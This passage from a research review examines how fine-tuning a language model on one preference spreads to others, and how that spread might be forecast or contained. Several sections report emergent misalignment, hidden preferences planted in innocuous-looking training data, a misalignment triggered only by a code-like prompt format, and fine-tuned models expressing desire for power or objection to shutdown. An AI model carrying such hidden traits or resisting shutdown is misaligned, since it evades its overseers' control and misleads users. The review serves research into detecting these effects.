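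This makes spillover easier to understand, but doesn't make it inevitable. Training could move tea along the direction and leave coffee where it was. Prompts can have a similarly narrow effect. When Gilg and colleagues told the models that they adored cheese, the predicted scores for tasks about cheese rose, and the models chose those tasks more often. Across such instructions, the predicted and actual changes correlated at about 0.95 on the tasks concerned. A single direction can therefore represent a narrow preference as well as a broad one. The direct test would be to fine-tune a model on one preference and track related ones, which Gilg and colleagues didn't do.

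One experiment tested whether the direction still works when the model plays another character. In Gemma's default character, the direction scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, by 4.5 points on average. When Gemma was prompted to be evil, the direction scored harmful tasks higher, by 1.2 points. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default ones (−0.15), but the direction found in the default character still predicted them, with a weak positive correlation of 0.24. Steering with the direction worked much better, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six characters.

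So Gemma can apparently switch from one set of preferences to another while using much of the same internal processing to turn them into choices. If training can cause such a switch, it would change many preferences at once, including some that have little to do with the training data.

### Who would say such a thing?

The best-known example of this comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. According to Ye and colleagues, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and Awasthi and colleagues note that its answers changed even on questions unrelated to birds. Someone living in the 19th century would use the old names and also believe it was the 19th century, while a fondness for old things wouldn't lead a model to that belief.

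*Story Imprinting* describes a general theory of this kind, the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published at Anthropic in 2026. In this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many people and fictional characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning data then serves as further evidence about what the assistant is like. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a character c after training is

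P(c given data) ∝ P(c) × P(data given c)

and the model's attitude to something new is the average attitude of all the characters, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose, for example, that a model initially gives a 19th-century speaker odds of one in a million, and that each old bird name is twice as likely to come from such a speaker as from a modern one. Twenty names multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the two speakers become equally likely. This assumes that every name is a separate piece of evidence. The numbers are invented, but they show how training data that looks trivial could have a large effect.

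If this explanation is right, a preference should spread to whatever else the likely speaker prefers, even on distant subjects. It should spread less when there is an innocent reason for the data, as with the insecure code requested for a class, or when the speaker's other views are hard to guess, as with the classical music snob.

*Story Imprinting* tested which characters influence a model most by fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about helpful characters and half about dismissive ones. Whenever somebody told a helpful character not to do something, the character started talking about bees. Dismissive characters in the same situation talked about crows. The experimenters also trained models with bees and crows swapped, in case one subject was easier to learn. When users later told the model not to do something, it talked about the helpful characters' subject in about 50% of conversations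 and the dismissive characters' subject in about 10%.

But the model had learned both habits. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it mostly produced the dismissive characters' habit instead. The same happened with sarcastic characters and with characters who pretended to help while giving harmful advice. The gap was smaller, about 30% against 20%, when the other character was equally polite but asked for help instead of giving it. Resemblance to the model's current character therefore affects how strongly a trait transfers.

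A second experiment separates the speaker from the subject more cleanly. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories in which one character argued for putting future generations first or for helping people alive today. The character also owned something with a university's name on it, such as an old sweatshirt. In one dataset, characters from elite universities defended future generations and the others defended people alive today. In the other dataset, the positions were reversed. Because both datasets contained arguments for both positions, overlap in subject between the stories and the test questions can't by itself explain a difference between the models trained on them.

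The models nevertheless differed considerably. The one whose elite characters cared most about the future gave future-focused answers to open questions 55% of the time, compared with 21% for the other. When choosing between two charities, they picked the future-focused one 72% and 45% of the time, respectively. Prestige may explain this, but the paper cites earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on what a model came to believe. The two tests also support different conclusions about which dataset had the effect. With universities assigned at random, the model gave future-focused answers 28% of the time, close to the lower figure, but chose the future-focused charity 69% of the time, close to the higher one.

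The paper doesn't count all this as support for the persona selection model, because its stories describe human beings in the third person and give no direct evidence about the assistant, and because no familiar type of person starts talking about bees when told not to do something. It suggests instead that the model matches patterns in its internal states. If the model's state in a chat is similar enough to its state before the bees came up in a story, the model brings up bees in the chat too. Helpful characters would then be influential because a helpful character in a story and a helpful assistant put the model into similar states. This is close to the explanation from shared weights, except that the speakers are similar as well as the subjects.

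### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

Neither explanation yet accounts for why training doesn't settle on a narrow change. A model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice could learn to be reckless only about money, which would fit the training data just as well as general recklessness would. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) compares these two solutions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach in that comparison, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability.

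The tea example shows how a narrow change could be less efficient. The shortest weight change that raises tea's score by 0.5 is (0.2, 0.1), which has a length of about 0.22 and also raises herbal tea by 0.4. Raising tea by the same amount without affecting herbal tea requires a change of (0, 0.5), which is more than twice as long. Any training method that favours small weight changes will therefore raise herbal tea too, unless the data counteracts this. The narrower change also raises bicycles by 1 as a side effect. A model with billions of weights has far more ways to avoid such side effects than a model with two, but leaving a neighbouring concept unchanged still requires a longer weight change whenever its gradient overlaps with the target's.

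Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They searched for a pair of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other but behaved noticeably better on other subjects. The differences they found were probably noise, because they shrank as the researchers added test questions. In most of their experiments, models that learned the financial advice better also behaved worse on other subjects.

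This search covered only one bad habit in one model, and it doesn't show that no narrow solution exists. Varying the learning rate also doesn't push the model toward a narrow solution. Adding examples of good advice on other subjects would be a more direct way to find one. Nobody seems to have made the comparison for ordinary preferences. The results of the spreadsheet experiment suggest that a model may learn a preference for analytical work in general more easily than one for spreadsheets alone, but the question is still open.

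### Do the two explanations compete?

They don't have to. Gradient-based training can change an answer only by changing weights, so every case of spillover has some description in terms of gradients, including the old bird names. The character explanation is then a more specific claim about why certain gradients overlap. Suppose part of every answer depends on a shared internal signal c that represents the speaker:

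f(x) = a(x) · c + the rest

where a(x) measures how much the speaker matters to question x. Training on x changes c in the direction of a(x), and this alters the answer to x′ in proportion to a(x′) · a(x). Questions about taxes and prisons would influence each other because a speaker's politics matters to both. A question about the boiling point of water would hardly change, because nearly all speakers give the same answer. The disagreement that remains is about how much of the spread goes through c and how much through the rest.

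*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the most direct evidence that such a signal matters. Before harmful fine-tuning, the experimenter had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical texts after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. Blocking the part of the activity that differed during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers on other subjects from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding activity in that part to the model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

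The paper concludes that the model infers what kind of author it is imitating. But the blocking also removed the bad advice the model was supposed to learn, so it may have prevented the model from playing any bad character. The result comes from one model and concerns harmful behaviour rather than a taste or an opinion.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the character explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They tested the models on 822 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and measured how far each request was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. Requests that were further away tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation for single requests is probably weaker, because Li and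 colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 requests and used the layer of each model that gave the best result.

They compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil character, harmfulness should depend on distance in the same way in both cases. Over four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil prompt. But the results with the prompt varied widely between models. The correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where the prompted and fine-tuned models showed about the same pattern.

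The comparison is evidence against a character that behaves the same way everywhere, but people's behaviour also varies with context. A mechanic who cheats customers may be honest with neighbours. In the fish-recipe experiment, misbehaviour spread to advice about money only when the conversation had something to do with the sea. Both results would fit a character that emerges most strongly in contexts resembling the training data. A finding by Li and colleagues is harder to explain by character. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and broad misalignment fell by about half on average. Bad medical advice should reveal much the same kind of author in either format, unless the rewriting made the bad intent less obvious.

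Spread also depends on which layers training changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes fine-tuning on unsafe behaviour with only three neighbouring layers allowed to change. A given increase in the behaviour in the trained area came with a larger increase in other areas when those layers were early in the model than when they were late. The choice of layers shouldn't matter if spread depends only on what the data reveals about a speaker. But it may affect how easily training can reach the model's signal for the speaker, in which case both explanations are partly right.

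Some earlier results are hard to explain by character alone. After left-leaning economics training, GPT-4.1 chose to turn left at a fork more often, which is not a habit of left-wing people. This makes sense if the political and physical uses of "left" share some weights. Changing Messi's team in a model also disrupts other facts about him, although a person who learned that he had moved to Miami would have no reason to change their mind about his birthplace.

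The explanation from shared weights has the opposite weakness, because some set of gradients will fit almost any result. Assumptions about speakers predict that the country music data will move opinions further than the classical music data, and that a classroom setting will make insecure code less harmful. The explanation from shared weights predicts neither result unless somebody measures the gradients beforehand.

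Neither explanation easily accounts for Terry's experiment with sports teams. A simple version of the character explanation predicts that the Southern and coastal models would move apart politically, but they changed in similar ways. Perhaps the training data contained too little evidence about the speaker's politics. Suppose that 60% of the fans of Southern teams are conservative, compared with 50% of everyone. A hundred team names could then raise the probability that the speaker is a Southern fan to nearly 100%, but they couldn't raise the probability that the speaker is conservative above 60%. Unlike the bird names in the earlier calculation, the team names are all evidence that the speaker is a Southern fan, so additional names soon add no evidence about politics.

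That would explain a weak political effect, but not why both models supported gun rights more or why they sometimes contradicted themselves. On the shared-weights explanation, the two datasets have very similar gradients because both teach the model to answer a question about its favourite team with a bare name. Any effect this has on other answers therefore appears in both models. Ye and colleagues noticed something similar in a sample of 64 of their datasets, which they had designed to cause eight different behaviours. Two thirds of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down. They suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with such questions, which the original model often met with disclaimers or standard refusals. This fits Terry's suggestion that both models had become more willing to express opinions.

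Researchers have mostly developed these explanations on different models and datasets, which makes them hard to test against each other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says it is still open why narrow training generalises so broadly. The university stories suggest an experiment that could help explain how preferences spread. A researcher could write one set of stories in which helpful characters like spreadsheets and dismissive ones dislike them, and a second set with those preferences swapped. The swap should reverse the spread to logic puzzles if the spread depends on the speaker, and make little difference if it depends only on the subject.

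## Can the spread be predicted before training?

The explanations so far cover spread that has already been measured, but developers want to know before training which other preferences a dataset will change, in which direction and by how much. Reading the dataset often doesn't help. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that gave models a hidden preference for pandas or Ronald Reagan. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data. Most forecasts therefore start from how the model processes the data before training.

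| What the forecaster computes | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| The model's answers with a few training examples in the prompt | political opinions, attitudes of a "conscious" model |
| The model's answers with the data's average internal activity added | favourite animals, leaders and places; safety |
| Similarity between the internal directions for two values | values |
| Similarity between gradients | facts, values, misaligned answers |
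| Similarity between the model's internal activity on two facts | facts |
| A keyword's probability before training | words and facts |
| How easily a simple classifier can read a category from the model's activity | facts |
| How often a fine-tuned model shows the trained behaviour | unsafe advice, sycophancy |

### Putting the examples in a prompt

The simplest way to predict the spread requires no access to the model's internals. Graham and colleagues put five question-and-answer pairs from a training set into GPT-4.1's system prompt and presented them as the model's own earlier answers. They instructed the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, not just economics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples.

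On new economics questions, the right-leaning prompt produced a shift of −0.21, compared with −0.26 after fine-tuning, and the left-leaning prompt produced a shift of +0.17, compared with +0.24. Negative numbers again mean a move to the right. The fine-tuned figures differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from another round of scoring. On other topics, the two prompts had very different effects.

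| Category | Right-leaning prompt | Right-leaning fine-tuning | Left-leaning prompt | Left-leaning fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | +0.11 | −0.31 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Health and medicine | +0.02 | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| History before 1900 | +0.01 | −0.22 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| Cultural taste | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Mean of all ten categories | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

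The preview captured about three quarters of the leftward spread and almost none of the rightward spread. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting indicates the direction of the shift, but for right-leaning economics it barely did, and on criminal justice it indicated the wrong direction. The original GPT-4.1 leans left, and five examples may not be enough to overcome that outside economics. Long examples of almost any kind may also move the model to the left. Examples from the classical music snob did so on most topics, although fine-tuning on the same data moved the model slightly to the right on average. The comparison doesn't include a prompt with balanced economics answers, which would have tested this.

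Comparing two opposite prompts cancels out any such common effect, just as comparing oppositely trained models does. The preview does better by this measure. The gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning prompts has the correct sign in all ten categories and averages 0.16, compared with 0.40 after fine-tuning. The preview still doesn't show which topics will move most, since criminal justice had the smallest gap in the preview but the largest after fine-tuning.

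The preview also partly predicted the odd result with food-safety advice in a wellness style, where scores rose even on the control questions. The prompt raised those scores by 0.19, and fine-tuning raised them by 0.27. The preview underestimated the effect much more on health questions, where the prompt raised scores by 0.14 and fine-tuning raised them by 0.49.

Graham and colleagues also tried the method on two datasets from other researchers. The first was the set of answers in which a model claims to be conscious. With ten of these answers in its prompt, GPT-4.1 expressed 20 attitudes, such as wanting more power or objecting to being shut down, 27.4% of the time on average. The fine-tuned model had expressed them 31.5% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was instead told to pretend to be conscious, it expressed them 82.3% of the time, so the examples predicted the fine-tuned model's rate far better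 than the instruction did.

The averages matched closely, but predictions for individual attitudes were off by about 14 percentage points on average. The prompted model expressed a desire for more power in 87% of cases, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned model, and sadness at the end of a conversation in 2%, compared with 24%. The attitudes ranked in a similar order by frequency in both models (a rank correlation of about 0.8, calculated from the published rates). The comparison leaves out the original model's rates, so some of this agreement may come from attitudes that model already had, such as caring about humans.

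The second dataset was the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The model's answers to unrelated questions scored 94 out of 100 for alignment when its prompt included examples of the code, compared with 88 after fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since a prompt won't override safety training. But a developer who used the prompted answers to predict the effect of fine-tuning would have concluded that the data was harmless.

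### Adding the data's average to the model

A prompt has room for only a few examples. Wang and colleagues instead summarise a dataset as one vector per layer. They run the untrained model on the training examples, record its internal activity at the last token of each, and take the average h̄. While the model answers test questions, they add this average to its activity a:

a′ = a + α · h̄

The number α sets the strength of the addition. In their timings, a forecast took between 10% and 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning. The test asked models for their favourite animal, leader or place. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named the preferred thing was:

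| Hidden preference in the data | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Three of the four forecasts were in the right direction, and two were close. The forecast for Reagan was a mild bias, but fine-tuning produced an almost total one. The forecast for New York failed because fine-tuning wiped out the model's existing preference for the city. Ordinary training data had the same effect, lowering the figure to 0.8%, so the cause was probably something about fine-tuning in general.

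The two close forecasts are also less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. With eight of the Reagan examples, α = 2 gave a forecast of 21%, but α = 3 gave 2.4%, because adding that much turns the model's output into nonsense. Before training, a developer would need some other way to choose α.

A test on safety had a similar outcome. Qwen3-14B responded unsafely to attacks more often after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, two of ordinary, harmless-looking instructions and two of code. The method predicted all four increases, but it also predicted that the instruction datasets would do the most damage. The code datasets did more, and secure code, surprisingly, did the most.

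These experiments concern preferences hidden in apparently unrelated data, and they test only for the preference each dataset was built to instil. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a model that had learned to favour pandas also came to favour other bears.

### Comparing values inside the model

The most direct test on related preferences comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters towards 49 of them, one value at a time, using DPO in one set of runs and supervised fine-tuning in another. They tested each trained model on all 66 values, using dilemmas in which acting on one value means giving up another.

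If the original model acts on a value in a share a of the dilemmas, and the trained model in a share a′, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25. Liu and colleagues compiled a table of these effects for every pair of trained value and tested value, then tried to predict them from the models as they were before this training.

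One predictor is the similarity between short written definitions of the two values, measured with a sentence-embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar vectors. The rank correlation between this similarity and the measured effects was 0.05, so the definitions were practically useless as a predictor. The same embedding model did substantially better when Liu and colleagues applied it to examples of behaviour.

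The best predictors used the model's own activity. One is the persona vector, a technique from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. For each value, the researcher computes

v = average activity on answers that follow the value − average activity on answers that oppose it

and then measures how closely the vectors of two values point in the same direction. Another predictor uses the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activity, which estimates the direction in which training would push it. The best result from such methods was a correlation of 0.45.

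The correlation can't reach 1, because the similarity of two values is the same in both directions but spread can differ. Training for honesty might reduce tact more than training for tact reduces honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any symmetrical predictor to 0.89, so asymmetry explains only a small part of the gap between 0.45 and 1. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. A developer could use the predictions to decide which side effects to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

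The vectors seem to capture something that different models share. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same across the eight combinations of model and training method, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues also used the vectors of an Olmo model that they had not trained to sort 266 values into four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. The effects of values in the same group were more similar than they would be in random groups, by 2.6 standard deviations. For an existing classification based on descriptions, the difference was 1.0. The advantage held for both the Qwen and Olmo models.

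A developer can also use a persona vector to examine a dataset. If h is the model's activity on a training answer, then

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

measures how far the answer lies along the direction for that trait. Answers about bicycles that lie unusually far along the direction for flattery would be a warning, even if nobody had labelled them as flattering. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* cites *Persona Vectors* as evidence that movement along such directions can predict changes in behaviour. Liu and colleagues' result concerns the similarity between two traits' directions, which is a different use of the vectors, so its correlation of 0.45 isn't a measure of how well projecting a dataset works.

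### Forecasts tested on facts

Some of the strongest correlations come from work on facts. In theory, the similarity of two gradients should best predict the spread, since it determines how a small training step on one question changes the answer to another. A model-editing method called GradSim compares the full gradients of two facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* compares GradSim with CLaRE, which needs less compute. CLaRE runs the model on each fact up to the last layer thought to store facts and records the activations there at the final token of the subject's name. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

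The paper tested both methods on three models and five editing techniques. For each model, it used 1,000 pairs, each made up of an edited fact and another fact. The rank correlation with the size of the side effects was 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim and 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, CLaRE took a third of the time and memory that GradSim did, and stored 16 kilobytes per fact instead of 32 gigabytes.

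CLaRE's correlations may be somewhat high because the researchers chose pairs that cover a wide range of side effects. A high correlation is easier to reach with such pairs than with randomly chosen facts, most of which presumably barely change. A separate analysis in the same paper gives lower values for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71, although these are still higher than GradSim's. Both methods were judged on the size of a change regardless of its direction. That would be a serious gap for preferences, because a developer needs to know whether the model will come to favor coffee more or less.

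Gradients predicted the effects of edits less well than CLaRE, which takes less compute. The gradient rule describes a small step of ordinary training, whereas an edit is one large, calculated change to a few layers. How much of that change reaches another fact depends on how much that fact's key overlaps with the edited fact's key, and the activity that CLaRE compares is close to those keys. CLaRE's advantage may therefore not carry over to fine-tuning. In the experiments on insecure code, for example, gradients predicted which answers fine-tuning would shift, though not which datasets would cause harm.

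A single word's probability is another predictor, and it takes even less compute to measure. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned one text containing the word "vermilion" and then used it for the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. Of the many measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability had the most robust correlation with how far the word spread in this way. The effect resembles the goblin habit, but the experiment tested single facts, not a learned liking for a word.

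Mehri and Schütze instead asked whether spread through a category would happen at all. Before teaching the models arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for places in Europe, they fitted a linear classifier to each model's activity on the names and measured how well the classifier picked out the category. They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

The classifier's accuracy predicted how far the labels spread, with correlations across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for that ability, the number of categories and examples, and how common the names are in pretraining text. Differences in how well the training examples were learned can't explain the result either,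 because every model learned them perfectly.

The classifier also helped to predict mistakes. When a model gave a city such as Munich the wrong label, that label belonged to one of the classifier's top three continents 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. If preferences behave in the same way, a liking for tea and cocoa should spread to coffee more reliably in a model whose activity on the word "coffee" clearly marks it as a hot drink. But the result may not carry over to preferences, because a label has no opposite and no reasons behind it.

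### Which distance matters?

Several experiments found that training had weaker effects on concepts less related in meaning to the trained one. Training on Latin affected Ancient Greek more than linguistics, and removing knowledge of hazardous biology harmed closely related topics most. Awasthi and colleagues found that moving one group of inputs further from another could increase spillover, but this doesn't conflict with the other results because it involves a different kind of distance.

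Awasthi and colleagues measured the distance between input vectors in small networks, but this distance is a poor guide to how much the gradients overlap. Suppose a linear model's target input is (1, 0). The input (3, 0) is 2 units away and has a spillover ratio of 3, while (0, 1) is closer, at about 1.4 units, and has a ratio of 0.

People usually judge distance in meaning by things such as whether two concepts appear in similar sentences or are linked by known facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared two such measures on the same kind of damage, a rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable the edited model finds a fact. One measure treats two facts as close if few steps separate them in a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts, and the other if their vectors are similar.

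| Distance from the edited facts | Knowledge graph | Similarity graph |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −0.66 | +1.18 |
| Two steps | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| Not connected | +2.61 | −0.80 |

After 200 MEMIT edits to closely connected facts, damage grew with distance in the knowledge graph and shrank with distance in the similarity graph. But the similarity graph isn't always the better guide. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of facts, damage fell with distance in the knowledge graph (from 14.5 to 7.0) and rose slightly with distance in the similarity graph (from 9.3 to 10.9).

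A short calculation shows how distance in representation relates to distance in gradients. Consider one layer of a model, with weights W, that turns activity h into Wh. Let g be the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to raise the preference score. The gradient for that layer is g hᵀ, and the inner product of two such gradients is

(g · g′) × (h · h′)

The first factor, g · g′, measures whether the same change in output would benefit both preferences. The second, h · h′, measures how similar the layer's activity is for the two questions, and CLaRE measures something close to it. Tea and coffee may have very similar activity, which makes h · h′ large. Training a preference for tea will still lower coffee's score if the output that favours tea counts against coffee, because g · g′ is then negative. Similar representations therefore suggest that two preferences will affect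 each other, but don't show whether both will rise. Descriptions in words are an even less direct guide, since they reflect what a concept means to a reader and may miss how the model processes it.

Even gradients can mislead if a researcher compares them only by cosine, which ignores their lengths. The spillover ratio equals the cosine multiplied by the length of the neighbour's gradient and divided by the length of the target's. In the earlier example with two weights, the cosine is 0.89 between tea and herbal tea and −0.95 between tea and coffee, so coffee seems to have the stronger connection. But coffee's gradient is short, so its spillover ratio was −0.6, compared with 0.8 for herbal tea.

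This helps explain why distance in meaning works for some comparisons and fails for others. Latin and Ancient Greek are close in nearly every sense, so the choice of measure hardly matters. Economics and medicine are far apart in subject, but answers to questions in both can depend on the same political outlook. Liu and colleagues' definitions probably failed for a similar reason, since two values can read very differently and still lead a model to act the same way.

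### How large will the change be, and where?

Most of these methods rank neighbouring concepts without predicting how far each will move, and those that do predict the distance tend to underestimate it. In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, Wang and colleagues predicted a 23% preference for pandas, but fine-tuning produced 63%.

The best forecasts of size come from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, but they require a measurement after training. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one area, such as medicine. They then compared how often each model did so in that area (p) and in another, such as do-it-yourself (p′). The two rates roughly followed a straight line:

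Φ⁻¹(p′) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100 much as log-odds do. With invented values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 10% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 6% of the time. At a medical rate of 50%, the do-it-yourself rate would be 21%, and at 90% it would be 49%. The slope β is in effect a spillover ratio on the probit scale. It stayed about the same when the researchers changed the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of data, as long as training could change every layer.

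When fitted to four of the models, the line typically accounted for 94% of the variation in the fifth for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Some models deviated considerably. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Each pair of areas also needs its own line, which requires training and testing several models before the first forecast. That could be worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes many models on similar data, but it doesn't help with a new kind of dataset.

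Even a forecast that works for one model may fail on an earlier or later version of it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the same insecure code at different points during pretraining. Some of the resulting models chose misaligned answers more often, others became slightly safer, and the direction switched several times. The dataset alone therefore can't determine even the direction of the change. Liu and colleagues found stable similarities between values, which suggests that finished models may differ less than these checkpoints, but a developer should still compute any forecast on the exact model they intend to train.

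The last difficulty is that every method described here needs a list of questions, facts or values to make forecasts about. Few developers would have thought to check, for example, whether a playful personality makes a model write about goblins. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect shifts on topics they didn't anticipate, and propose automating the search for them.

For facts, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* has taken a step towards such a search by comparing all pairs in a collection of 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact of Kate Winslet's citizenship was strongly linked to 1,257 others. One cluster contained facts about 397 subjects, and most of its links connected facts about different subjects, so an editor who checked only facts about the person being edited would have missed them. A similar map of preferences could start from persona vectors for thousands of tastes, opinions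 and habits, but it would cover only those that a person or another model had included.

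## Can a change of values be kept narrow, and should it be?

Forecasts of spread are still rough, so several groups have tried to prevent it instead. Any method that weakens training will also weaken the spread, so a reduction in spread alone doesn't show that a method is useful. A useful containment method lowers the spillover ratio, which means it reduces the neighbours' shifts proportionally more than the target's.

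### Diluting the data

The simplest way to keep the change narrow is to mix ordinary examples into the training data. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on their slanted economics answers mixed with an equal number of generic assistant answers. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift on other subjects. The remaining shift was significant in all ten ideological categories for that model, but in only two for the right-leaning model.

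The baseline may explain part of this difference. Training on balanced economics answers had also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so some of the rightward shift did not come from the slant. Ordinary chat may have undone that part most easily. Halving the spread helps only if the model keeps more than half of its new opinions on economics. Otherwise, a shorter training run might have worked just as well.

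Diluting training data with harmless examples can hide a change of values without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then added a system prompt asking for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the data, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either. If political opinions behave the same way, a developer who dilutes slanted economics data should also ask the model about prisons in the style of an economics essay.

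### Freezing the neurons that political topics share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, restricted which weights training could change. They worked with neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers, each of which produces one number (its activation) for every token. For each of the six topics in Chen and colleagues' IdeoINST dataset, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model. Both copies then processed the same text, and each neuron i received a score for how differently it behaved in the two:

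S_i = √( average over tokens of [activation in right copy − activation in left copy]² )

The neurons with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, count as political for that topic. Zhang and colleagues call a neuron "general" if it makes the list for all six topics and "topic-specific" otherwise. General neurons made up about 4.35% of each model and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so the lists for different topics were nearly the same. This fits the explanation that preferences spread through shared weights. But the score isn't adjusted for how active a neuron usually is, so a neuron with large activations could make every list for that reason alone.

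To check what the neurons do, Zhang and colleagues copied the neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it answered questions. Copying the activations of the general neurons moved the answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the topic concerned.

Their training method, InhibitFT, sets the gradients of the general neurons to zero, so that only the other weights can learn. To measure spread, they squared the shifts on the five untrained topics, averaged them and took the square root. Opinions run from −1 (left) to 1 (right). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after right-leaning training:

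| Topic of the training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 20%, which seems to be the absolute fall from 0.63 to 0.42. Relative to the original spread, the reduction is a third, and in the other three models it is 35 to 40%. The trained topic still shifted about as much as before, so the method makes the change narrower. Automatic scores for the grammar and relevance of the answers barely changed.

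Most of the spread remained, however, and freezing more neurons increased it. When the lists covered the top 25% of neurons instead of the top 5%, the spread from training on crime rose from 0.43 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the longer lists separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the longer list includes everything on the shorter one, so the general neurons were still frozen. Perhaps training then made larger changes to other weights the topics share, such as those in the attention layers.

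The method also takes a lot of preparation, since the developer must fine-tune 12 copies of a model before making the one they want. It protects only against spread between topics that somebody has listed. The neurons that link taxes to prisons, for example, may not be the ones that link country music to taxes or prisons.

### Correcting the reward

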